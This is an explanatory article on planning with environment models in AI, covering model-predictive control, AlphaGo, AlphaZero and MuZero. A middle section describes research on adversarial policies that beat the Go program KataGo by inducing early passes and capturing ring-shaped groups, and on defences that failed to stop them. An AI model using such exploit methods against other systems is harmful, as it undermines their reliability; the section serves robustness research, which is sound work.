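# Why planning with a model is hard when the real environment's rules cannot be written down

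## What a planner needs from a model of its environment

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their results. The program or machine that acts is called the agent, and its environment is everything outside it that it acts on and observes. To plan, the agent needs a model, meaning anything that predicts the environment's next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. In a board game, the rules provide the model because they determine which position follows each move. The developers of AlphaGo, the Go program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2016, could therefore supply the rules directly. A wet pavement, a cooling plant or an online shop has no such rules to supply, so someone has to approximate the model by writing equations or fitting one to recorded data, and the approximation will be wrong somewhere.

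### A cart with two routes

A motorised cart carries parcels across a yard to a gate. It can take a shortcut over wet paving or a longer detour that stays dry. The *state* is the set of facts about the environment at one moment that determine what can happen next: the cart's position, its speed and how slippery the paving is. An *action* is something the cart can do in that state, such as turning onto the shortcut. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next. It may involve chance, since the same turn onto the same paving only sometimes ends in a skid. The *reward* is a number that scores each transition, and it can be negative. In this example, arriving at the gate adds 10, the shortcut subtracts 1 for time and battery charge, and the detour subtracts 4. A skid subtracts 20 for broken parcels, but the cart still arrives.

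A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action, such as "take the detour whenever the paving looks wet." The *value* of a state or a policy is the total future reward expected from it. Researchers often multiply later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so the value becomes the expected sum of $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, but the trip across the yard is short enough to leave $\gamma$ at 1. A *rollout* is a sequence of steps imagined with the model, such as turn, roll forward, skid, recover, arrive. The planner is the procedure that uses the model to compare possible actions, and its *horizon* is how many steps ahead it looks. A planner whose horizon ended at the turn would compare a penalty of 1 with a penalty of 4 and miss both the skid and the gate.

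With a longer horizon, the calculation is easy. If $p$ is the chance of a skid, the shortcut is worth $10 - 1 - 20p = 9 - 20p$, and the detour is worth $10 - 4 = 6$ regardless of $p$.

| Chance of a skid | Value of shortcut | Value of detour | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 6 | Shortcut |
| 15% | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 20% | 5 | 6 | Detour |

Suppose the model's estimate of the chance is 5% and the true chance is 20%. The planner takes the shortcut, expecting 8, and on average gets 5. Its prediction was off by 3, but the decision loses only 1 per trip, because the detour would have brought in 6. Many other errors do no harm. If the true chance were 14%, the shortcut would still be the right choice. If the estimate were 50% and the true chance 20%, the cart would correctly take the detour despite the large error. An error changes the choice only when the estimate and the true chance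 fall on opposite sides of 15%, and even then the loss is small if the true chance is close to 15%.

The 15% threshold depends on the penalties as much as on the paving. If clearing some obstacles lowers the detour's penalty from 4 to 2, the choice flips at 5%, which is exactly the model's estimate. With a true chance of 10%, the model was comfortably accurate enough before but is now too crude, even though the wet stones haven't changed.

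Research on learned models also suggests that a planner needs accuracy mainly where it affects decisions. Developers usually train these models to predict the next observation and then evaluate them on how well they do so. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that this objective doesn't match the needs of planning, because accuracy everywhere is sufficient but unnecessary, and a model of finite capacity cannot achieve it. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) proposes measuring error over several predicted steps in only those parts of the state that affect the decision. This measure predicted planning success better than total error did, and the effect grew stronger as the planner looked further ahead. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), DeepMind's announcement of a later game-playing program, makes a similar point by noting that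 knowing an umbrella keeps off the rain is more useful than modelling the pattern of the drops. However, somebody has to know which errors matter before the planner starts, and the detour example shows that this can change suddenly.

### Where the model comes from

A *given model* is one that people supply, as rules or as a simulator. A *learned model* is one that a program fits to recorded experience, and much of the recent literature calls it a world model. The simplest learned model is a table of counts. In their survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) estimate the probability of a next state by dividing the number of times it followed a given action in a given state by the number of times the agent took that action there. If the agent skidded on one of twenty crossings, the estimated probability of a skid is 5%.

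Twenty crossings are too few to estimate the chance of a skid reliably. If the true chance is 20%, twenty crossings will still produce one skid or none about 7% of the time, so an accurate count can still lead to the cart taking the wrong route. Tables also grow exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a state, so researchers prefer methods, such as neural networks, that generalise from similar cases. These methods need less data per state, but their predictions for states between the observed ones are guesses.

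Moerland and colleagues define a model as *reversible access* to the environment's dynamics. Whether the model is given or learned, the planner can use it to work out what would follow from one action, then return to the same starting state and try another. Actions in the real yard are irreversible, so once the cart has skidded, it has to carry on from wherever it ended up.

*Model-free* learning works within that restriction by learning a policy or values from experience without planning through a model. A model-free cart would try both routes many times, keep a running average of the reward from each, and come to favour the detour without ever predicting a skid. It can't be misled by a wrong model, but if the true chance of a skid is 20%, a hundred trial crossings mean about twenty real skids. Nobody would accept that many failures from a lorry or a surgical robot.

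### Planning at the moment of action, or beforehand

An agent that has a model can use it at two different times. In *decision-time planning*, it searches through possible futures whenever it has to act. In *background planning*, the developers use rollouts from the model to train a policy in advance, and the policy then picks actions without searching. *World Models* (2026), a survey, divides current methods the same way.

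The choice is partly between speed and flexibility. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that decision-time planning is much slower, but it lets developers train a model on data without rewards and then plan for any reward they choose. If the cart is carrying glassware, so that the penalty for a skid becomes 100, a decision-time planner with the 5% model immediately values the shortcut at 4 and goes round. A policy trained with the old penalty will keep taking the shortcut until someone retrains it. Both approaches are still vulnerable to a bad model, because the false 5% distorts training in one and the search in the other.

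Whether decision-time or background planning works better seems to depend on the implementation. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compared the two for tasks that need fast responses. Background planning did better in the classical forms, but in the modern forms decision-time planning did as well or better, both when the agent was still learning its model and when it had to transfer what it had learned to a new setting.

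Many systems now combine a trained policy with search through a learned model, so they need a rule for when a new plan should overrule the policy. The method in *Second Thoughts* (2026) first uses the model to simulate the policy's own action sequence several times from the same state, then compares the alternatives with those rollouts. On precision manipulation tasks, this raised average success to 53%, from 32% for planning without the check. So searching through a learned model can leave an agent worse off than using the same model more sparingly.

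### Model-predictive control

Engineers have a long-established form of decision-time planning called *model-predictive control*: plan a few steps ahead, carry out only the first, observe the result and plan again. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trace it to the chemical industry of the 1970s. Chemical processes have hard limits, on temperature for instance, which the method can take into account explicitly, and they change slowly enough that even the computers of the time could finish the calculation before the next action was due. Robots now repeat it tens or hundreds of times a second. One cycle runs as follows:

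1. Measure the current state, $x_0$.
2. Take a candidate sequence of $N$ actions, $u_0$ to $u_{N-1}$, where $N$ is the horizon, and predict the state after each action with the model, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$.
3. Add up the predicted costs, $\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g(x_k, u_k) + h(x_N)$. The last term, the terminal cost, stands in for everything beyond the horizon.
4. Search for the sequence with the lowest total that breaks none of the limits.
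5. Carry out its first action, $u_0$, and discard the rest. Then measure the state again and start over.

Throwing away nearly the whole plan lets the planner use each new measurement in its next decision. If a gust pushes the cart half a metre to the left, the next plan starts from the new position, so the error does not build up as it would if the cart followed its first plan to the end without correction.

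Fresh measurements correct the starting state of each plan, but the 5% error stays in the model and carries into every new plan unless a separate learning procedure updates the model. Replanning also cannot undo a skid that has already happened.

A planner with a short horizon can detect a danger too late to avoid it. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car that approaches an obstacle at speed. While the obstacle lies beyond the horizon, the best plan is to keep going. By the time the model predicts a collision, braking can no longer prevent it. Designers guard against this with a well-chosen terminal cost, or by requiring every plan to end in a state known to be manageable, such as one from which the car can still stop. They can also lengthen the horizon, but the planner then depends more on the model's accuracy, because small errors compound from step to step and a wider search has more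 chances to settle on a plan that the model overrates.

### Four ways to be without a model

A model can be accurate even when outcomes depend on chance. One that correctly gives a 20% chance of a skid is as good as a model of that paving can be, even though it cannot predict whether the next crossing will go well. Other problems make planning hard, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes nobody knows the laws in a form that predicts anything useful. No textbook has an equation that turns a photograph of mossy, rain-covered stone into a probability of skidding. The developers then have to learn the whole relationship from data, which cover only what happened during recording. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that physical systems keep changing and that the most important events, including safety-critical failures, may never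 appear in the training data. For example, a model of the yard trained on data from a dry summer would have hardly any skids to learn from.

In other cases the laws are known and only some constants are missing. An engineer can write down how a braking cart slows under friction without knowing the friction coefficient of the paving. Schoukens and Ljung's *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) uses the term "off-white" model for physical equations with one or more unknown constants, which the engineer estimates from measurements. This needs far less data than learning the laws from nothing, but an experiment may not determine every constant, and any flaw in the equations can corrupt the estimates. If the engineer leaves out the drag in the wheel bearings, the fitting procedure will attribute that drag to the paving, and the model will overestimate the cart's grip.

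A third obstacle is hidden state. Even when the model's laws and constants are right, the sensors may not reveal which state the agent is in. Stanford HAI's *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), an interview with the Stanford engineer Mykel Kochenderfer, gives the example of a van that blocks a self-driving car's view of a pedestrian. The usual approach is to maintain a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and update it with every observation. Suppose the cart's camera cannot tell water from ice, and the chance of a skid is 5% on water and 45% on ice. If the belief gives ice a probability of 25%, the overall chance of a skid is 15%, the point at which the two routes tie. A thermometer might help here because it could help distinguish water from ice, which a better model of skidding would not do.

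A planner also has to account for how other people will respond to it. Someone walking along the shortcut may step aside for the cart, stop, or wave it through, depending partly on how the cart approaches. Kochenderfer treats uncertainty about how others will respond to an agent's actions as separate from uncertainty about the state or the model. This is a particular problem for learned models. Recordings from a cart that drives slowly and cautiously show how people behave around that kind of driving, and if a planner uses them to justify driving faster, the people in the yard may no longer behave as they did in the recordings.

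A single task can easily involve all four. By 2019, planning algorithms had beaten human champions at checkers, chess, Go and poker, and had been used in logistics and chemical synthesis. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) observe that all of these algorithms relied on knowing the environment's dynamics, through the rules of a game or an accurate simulator. This kept them from direct use in "real-world domains like robotics, industrial control, or intelligent assistants". The team set out to narrow this gap with MuZero, a program that learned its own model by playing.

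## Go: planning with the rules supplied

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. Most rule sets forbid a move that would repeat an earlier position. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Even with these rules as its model, a planner cannot follow every line of play to the end because there are far too many, so it also needs a way to judge unfinished games. Chess programmers wrote formulas that scored features such as material and king safety. No scientist managed to find rules of thumb that worked for Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

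### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge moves and positions from data, while its search used the supplied rules of Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the program's two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each move, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. AlphaGo also played simulated games forward from the positions it was considering and combined their results with the value network's estimate. It won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

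AlphaGo's networks had first learned from human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017 and described in a journal the following year, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, also dropped a technique that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it, which doesn't change how good a Go position is. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go against itself in 34 hours, then beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained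 for three days 60–40, with a minute per move. The match doesn't show which method is better at its best, because DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer than three days.

### One simulation, step by step

AlphaZero chooses moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each node of the tree is a position and each branch is a move. The search consists of many simulations, and every simulation has four steps:

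1. **Select.** Start at the current position and walk down the tree. At each position $s$, take the move $a$ with the highest value of
$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$
Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of earlier simulations that took this move, $P(s,a)$ is the probability the network gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has tried any move from $s$, and $c$ is a constant.
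2. **Expand.** When the walk reaches a move whose resulting position is not yet in the tree, call the simulator. It applies the rules to produce the new position, checks whether the game is over and determines which moves are legal.
3. **Evaluate.** If the game is still going, the neural network returns a probability for each move and a value $v$, its estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. If the game is over, the rules supply the true result and the program needs no estimate.
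4. **Back up.** Add the result to the average for every move on the path, reversing its sign from one player's moves to the other's. Then return to the current position and begin again.

The selection formula balances moves that have done well against moves the search has barely tried. Suppose $c$ is 1 and the search has visited moves from a position 100 times. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 79 visits and an average result of 0.20, so it scores $0.20 + 0.5 \times 10/80 \approx 0.26$. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 9 visits and an average result of 0.10, so it scores $0.10 + 0.2 \times 10/10 = 0.30$. The search tries B next, even though A has done better so far. If B keeps returning 0.10, its bonus shrinks and the search goes back to A within a few simulations.

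In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move, which took about a fifth of a second in Go. In its matches it examined about 16,000 Go positions a second, or nearly a million in a one-minute move, and then played the move the search had visited most. Conventional programs search many more positions. In chess, the leading program Stockfish examined 70 million a second against AlphaZero's 80,000, but AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games because its network directed the search to the more promising moves.

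The search also produces the training data. Let $\pi$ be the share of visits that each move received and $z$ the final result of the game. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p,$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the choices the search made. The next search then starts from better guesses. Every $z$ comes from applying the rules to a finished game, so the training signal never depends on anybody's opinion of who was winning.

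### What the rules provide

A board game supplies several things that are hard to get elsewhere, most obviously exact transitions: the rules determine what position follows each move. If a model predicted the result of each move correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would get every position in a line of 50 moves right only about 60% of the time. Much of the search would then be spent on positions that could never arise. MuZero later showed that a learned model can be good enough for Go, but AlphaZero didn't need one because it was given the rules.

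Go also has a **fully visible state**. Both players see every stone, and the program can store the earlier positions it needs for the repetition rule. If some stones were hidden, the search would have to rely on an estimate of where they were, and a move that wins in one arrangement might lose in another.

The search must return to the same position 800 times to run 800 simulations from it, so it depends on **free resets**. Without them, it could try only one continuation. An agent that has just submitted an order on a live website has this problem, because it can't go back and try something else. Developers can also use resets in training, by starting practice games from any position they think the program handles badly.

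Each simulation also takes very little computation. If a game lasts about 200 moves, AlphaZero's 21 million training games involved more than three trillion simulations. At an hour per game on physical equipment, the games alone would take about 2,400 years. A planner whose simulator needs much more computation can run only a few simulations per decision, so it relies more on the network's untested guesses.

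A Go program also has a **closed list of moves**, the 361 points and the option to pass, so it can assign a probability to every possible move. A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and an assistant can type any sentence, so a planner for either has to generate candidates first. It cannot pick a good action that was never among the candidates, however well it searches.

Finally, the rules give an **unambiguous score**. Without one, a person or another learned model would have to judge each outcome, and the search would tend to find outcomes that the judge overrates. But even an unambiguous score can differ from what people mean by winning. Computer Go programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the stones as they stand when both players pass. Human players normally agree first to remove stones that are bound to die. A program can therefore lose on the count after passing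 in a position that human players would consider won.

### How to beat a program that knows the rules

Even with these advantages, a program relies on learned estimates to judge play beyond the reach of its search. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested this in Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to work out perfect play. Agents trained in the AlphaZero style played strongly but persistently strayed from the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Adding information from the solved games to their training brought them much closer to perfect play.

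Nobody can check Go in this way, because it has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The attacking programs made only legal moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

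The attacker learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman opponent and learn little, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As the attacker improved, they moved on to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more deeply.

The first successful attack exploited Tromp-Taylor scoring by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attack lost all 1,000 games.

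Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker against the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. It steers the game so that KataGo builds a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds the group and captures it. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a level at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million simulations, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, though, because it has found one weakness in KataGo and otherwise plays Go badly.

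One of the team, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. By comparison, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, he started each game with two extra stones, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting.

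### Where the error lies

KataGo's simulator handles a ring-shaped group correctly, removing the stones if the search reaches their capture. The mistake is in the network's estimate of earlier positions. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

More search helps, though slowly, because it can then reach the capture. Silver and colleagues argued that tree search tolerates a network's errors well because they tend to cancel out when averaged over many positions. That works when some estimates are too high and others too low. With a ring, the network seems to overrate nearly all the positions in that part of the tree, so their average is still too high. The policy network can make this worse by giving the dangerous moves such low probabilities that the search rarely tries them.

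The attacker's strange moves win because KataGo's value estimates are wrong for the positions they lead to. KataGo's search also predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, and the attacker plays nothing like KataGo, but this mismatch alone does not explain the losses. If KataGo's values were correct for best play on both sides, an opponent who chose unexpectedly weak moves could only do worse against it.

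KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled that the problem with ring-shaped groups first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, and that other Go programs he tested then had it too. He has suggested that the networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

### Attempts at a defence

The obvious repair is to train on positions with ring-shaped groups. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from such positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon became almost immune to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired networks and tested two defences of their own.

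In one defence, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained an attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If local processing caused the weakness, the transformer should have avoided it.

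| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
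| The same network and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by FAR.AI, the research institute that employed several of the team. The table shows that none of the defences solved the problem, although the nine rounds made new attacks harder to find at high search settings. The attackers differ from row to row, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. All the attacks in the table are variations on the ring. To a human, the differences are subtle and no variant is much harder to defend against than another, but a network trained against one could still lose to the next.

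Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations. KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the repetition rule forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves. The sacrifice would have gained nothing even without the rule.

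Since the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds the positions it misjudges. Defending against any one known attack takes little computing, but finding new attacks to train on takes a lot. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much computing as the defending side. The team therefore proposes finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, or training against a population of different opponents.

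The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and training has continued since then. KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, which are generally stronger for the same amount of computing. But the earlier transformer had a 78% loss rate, so there is little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will remove the weakness.

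## MuZero: learning a model by playing

KataGo's errors came from its value estimates, since its simulator applied the rules of Go perfectly. MuZero, which DeepMind first described in 2019, keeps AlphaZero's tree search but replaces the simulator with a neural network trained on its own games, so it can be wrong about what a move leads to as well as about who is winning. It still matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. The same method set a record on Atari video games, where it learned only from the screen images, the controls and the score.

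### Three learned functions

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- **Representation**, $s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$, turns recent observations into a block of numbers called the internal state. In Go, the observations are the last eight board positions. In Atari games, they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.
- **Dynamics**, $r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$, takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state. It does the job that the rules did in AlphaZero.
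- **Prediction**, $p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$, takes an internal state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of the value, much like AlphaZero's network.

Suppose MuZero's search evaluates a move in the corner and a reply next to it. The representation function encodes the current board as $s^0$. The dynamics function turns $s^0$ and the corner move into $s^1$, then $s^1$ and the reply into $s^2$. The prediction function estimates from $s^2$ who is winning. After the first step, the search uses only these encoded states, not pictures of a board. Each simulation calls the dynamics and prediction functions at most once each, so the search takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's.

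Many Atari games award points during play, so MuZero's search adds the predicted rewards along a path to the predicted value at its end. For two steps of look-ahead, the estimate is $r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \gamma^2 v^2$, where $r^1$ and $r^2$ are the predicted rewards, $v^2$ is the predicted value after the second step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

As in model-predictive control, MuZero starts a new search from a fresh observation after every action, so prediction errors build up only within a single search.

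### Training on five steps at a time

MuZero stores the games it plays and trains all three functions together on short stretches of them. The training program picks a position from a stored game, encodes it, and feeds the dynamics function the next five actions that MuZero really took. Researchers call this unrolling the model. At the starting position and after each action, the program compares the predictions with what the record contains, and adjusts the networks to reduce

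$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k) + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p_t^k)\right] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $K$ is 5. The three $\ell$ terms measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. Here $u$ is the reward MuZero received and $z$ is the target for the value. As in AlphaZero's training, $\pi$ is the share of search visits that each action got, and the last term penalises large network weights.

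In board games, $z$ is the final result and the reward term drops out. An Atari game can last half an hour, so the program doesn't wait for the end. It adds up the next ten rewards and then uses the search's own value estimate, $\nu$, for everything later:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} u_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} \nu_{t+10}.$$

Part of the Atari target is therefore a guess.

An error in the fifth prediction leads to corrections in all five uses of the dynamics function. This trains the function to produce internal states that remain useful after it has processed its own output several times, as it must during a search.

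### Value equivalence

MuZero is trained to predict the reward, value and policy, but its predicted internal state has no target of its own, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. Earlier planners for Atari games tried to predict the next screen, which used much of the network's capacity on scenery. MuZero's model can leave out a flickering background that doesn't affect the score.

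The theory behind this is *value equivalence*. Given a policy $\pi$ and a function $V$ that assigns a value to every state, a model $P$ implies a one-step estimate of how good each state is:

$$(T_P^{\pi}V)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

This is the expected reward for the next step plus the expected value of the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if they produce the same sum in every state for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. Their predictions of the next state can differ completely, as long as the sums match.

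Whether two models are equivalent depends on which policies are considered. Take the cart from the first section, whose model puts the chance of a skid at 5% when the true chance is 20%. For the policy "always take the detour", the false model and the true one both give a value of 6, so they are equivalent. For "always take the shortcut", the false model gives 8 and the true one 5. A cart that had only ever taken the detour could have predicted all its rewards correctly and still be badly wrong about the shortcut.

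A less demanding version, proper value equivalence, drops the one-step comparisons and requires only that the model give the correct long-run value for every policy in the set. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that reducing a simplified form of MuZero's loss also limits how far the model can be from meeting this condition. But to guarantee the best possible plan, the set has to include every policy that picks a definite action in each state, and MuZero's games cover only a small fraction of those policies.

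### What MuZero was still told

DeepMind described MuZero as mastering games without their rules. Its search uses no rules except at the root of the tree, the real current position, where the game program supplies the list of legal moves. Deeper in the tree, the search can try illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very low probabilities because they never occur in the training games.

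The search also gets no signal when a game has ended. It can continue past checkmate, so training treats a finished game as a state that repeats forever with the same value. If the network has learned this properly, the extra simulated moves don't make the search less accurate.

MuZero still depended on the rules outside its search. A conventional program ran all of the training games, removed captured stones and determined the winner. Schrittwieser and colleagues also supplied a fixed list of possible actions and chose the observations with the rules in mind. In chess, for example, they gave the network the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly. They left out games such as poker, in which players hide their cards.

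MuZero worked without exact transitions but still had most of the other advantages of a board game, including a clear score and practice games that could be restarted with almost no effort. A robot's developers would have to find substitutes for these advantages too.

### Results in Go and Atari

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, even though its network did less computation for each position in the tree. A more demanding test of the model was to let the trained program search for longer than it had in training. Raising the time per move from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds increased MuZero's rating by more than 1,000 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player should score over 99%. If the model's errors had accumulated, the bigger search would have helped little or even made its play worse. MuZero's rating rose with search time almost exactly as AlphaZero's did, although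 AlphaZero searched with the real rules.

The Atari test covered 57 games, each scored on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games.

MuZero also failed outright in a few games. It learns its model from its own play, so it can't learn about rewards it never reaches. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete a long series of actions before scoring anything, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. Its results in *Pitfall!* and *Venture* were similar.

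Search also helped much less in Atari than in Go. Scores rose slightly as the number of simulations grew, levelled off at around 100 and then fell a little. MuZero did well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without looking ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was probably less accurate in Atari, and that by the end of training the policy network had already learned most of what search could contribute. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

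Search mattered during training. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the same network learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score when it was trained without search and with a standard model-free objective in place of MuZero's. Versions of MuZero that ran more simulations per move in training improved faster, although even six simulations, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough to learn a good policy.

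### Ten years of play for each game

For MuZero's main Atari result, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a separate network for each of 57 games, using 20 billion frames per game. The games run at 60 frames a second, so that is about 10.6 years of continuous play per game, or around 600 years for all 57.

The training took 12 hours, because many copies of each game ran at once and much faster than normal. Nobody can speed up a real robot arm like this. A hundred arms working day and night could collect 10.6 years of experience in about 39 days and learn the equivalent of one game, but someone would have to put the objects back after every attempt and repair whatever broke. Actions early in training are close to random, which is harmless in *Ms. Pac-Man* but could lead to expensive repairs on a real arm.

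A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, needed a hundredth as much play. It searches positions from stored games again with the latest network, which provides better training targets without new experience. With 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, it reached a median of 731%, while the best model-free program in the comparison reached 431% with the same amount. A machine could feasibly practise one task for 39 days, but that is still a long time, and searching old positions again provides no information about actions the machine has never tried.

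### What the model has learned

Two groups have since examined MuZero's model directly. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained small versions of MuZero on five games and added a decoder, a network that turns the model's internal states back into boards or screens. The decoder had little overall effect on how well the programs played.

In 9x9 Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards matched the real ones fairly well, although stones blurred after about 20 imagined moves. In the three Atari games, the decoded screens deteriorated much more once the model went beyond the five steps used in training, and small moving objects were reproduced worst. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the decoder couldn't show the ball even before the model had predicted anything.

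When the ball is missing from a decoded image, the internal state may still contain information about it, since the decoder may be bad at drawing small things. But decoding was also worse for positions from early in training, which the finished program no longer reached. Guei and colleagues found that planning could compensate for many of the model's errors, but that very large search trees could make play worse.

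Blurry pictures would not matter if the predicted values were right. In *What Model Does MuZero Learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2024) tested those values. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 on *Breakout*. All three environments were deterministic, so the true result of any sequence of actions was easy to calculate.

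In the first and most favourable test, each model predicted the rewards from the agent's own behaviour. Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew steadily with the horizon, even within the number of steps used in training, which was ten for the control tasks and five for *Breakout*. So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

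He and colleagues then calculated the error for every sequence of four actions, or eight in the pole task, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. In the two control tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies the same agent learned later. This is a serious problem for planning, because a search cannot find a good new way of acting if the model wrongly predicts that it is bad.

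To see how much this affects planning, the team replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the results depended more on the model. In some tests, they also removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. Without guidance, planning with the learned model was somewhat useful in the pole task but failed completely in the other two. With guidance, it improved on the policy network in both control tasks, though by much less than planning with the true model did. It brought no improvement in *Breakout*.

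The policy network in MuZero therefore seems to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, as well as directing it to promising moves, as in AlphaZero. He and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of learning a model comes from the better value and policy networks it produces, and that the search itself makes only a limited contribution.

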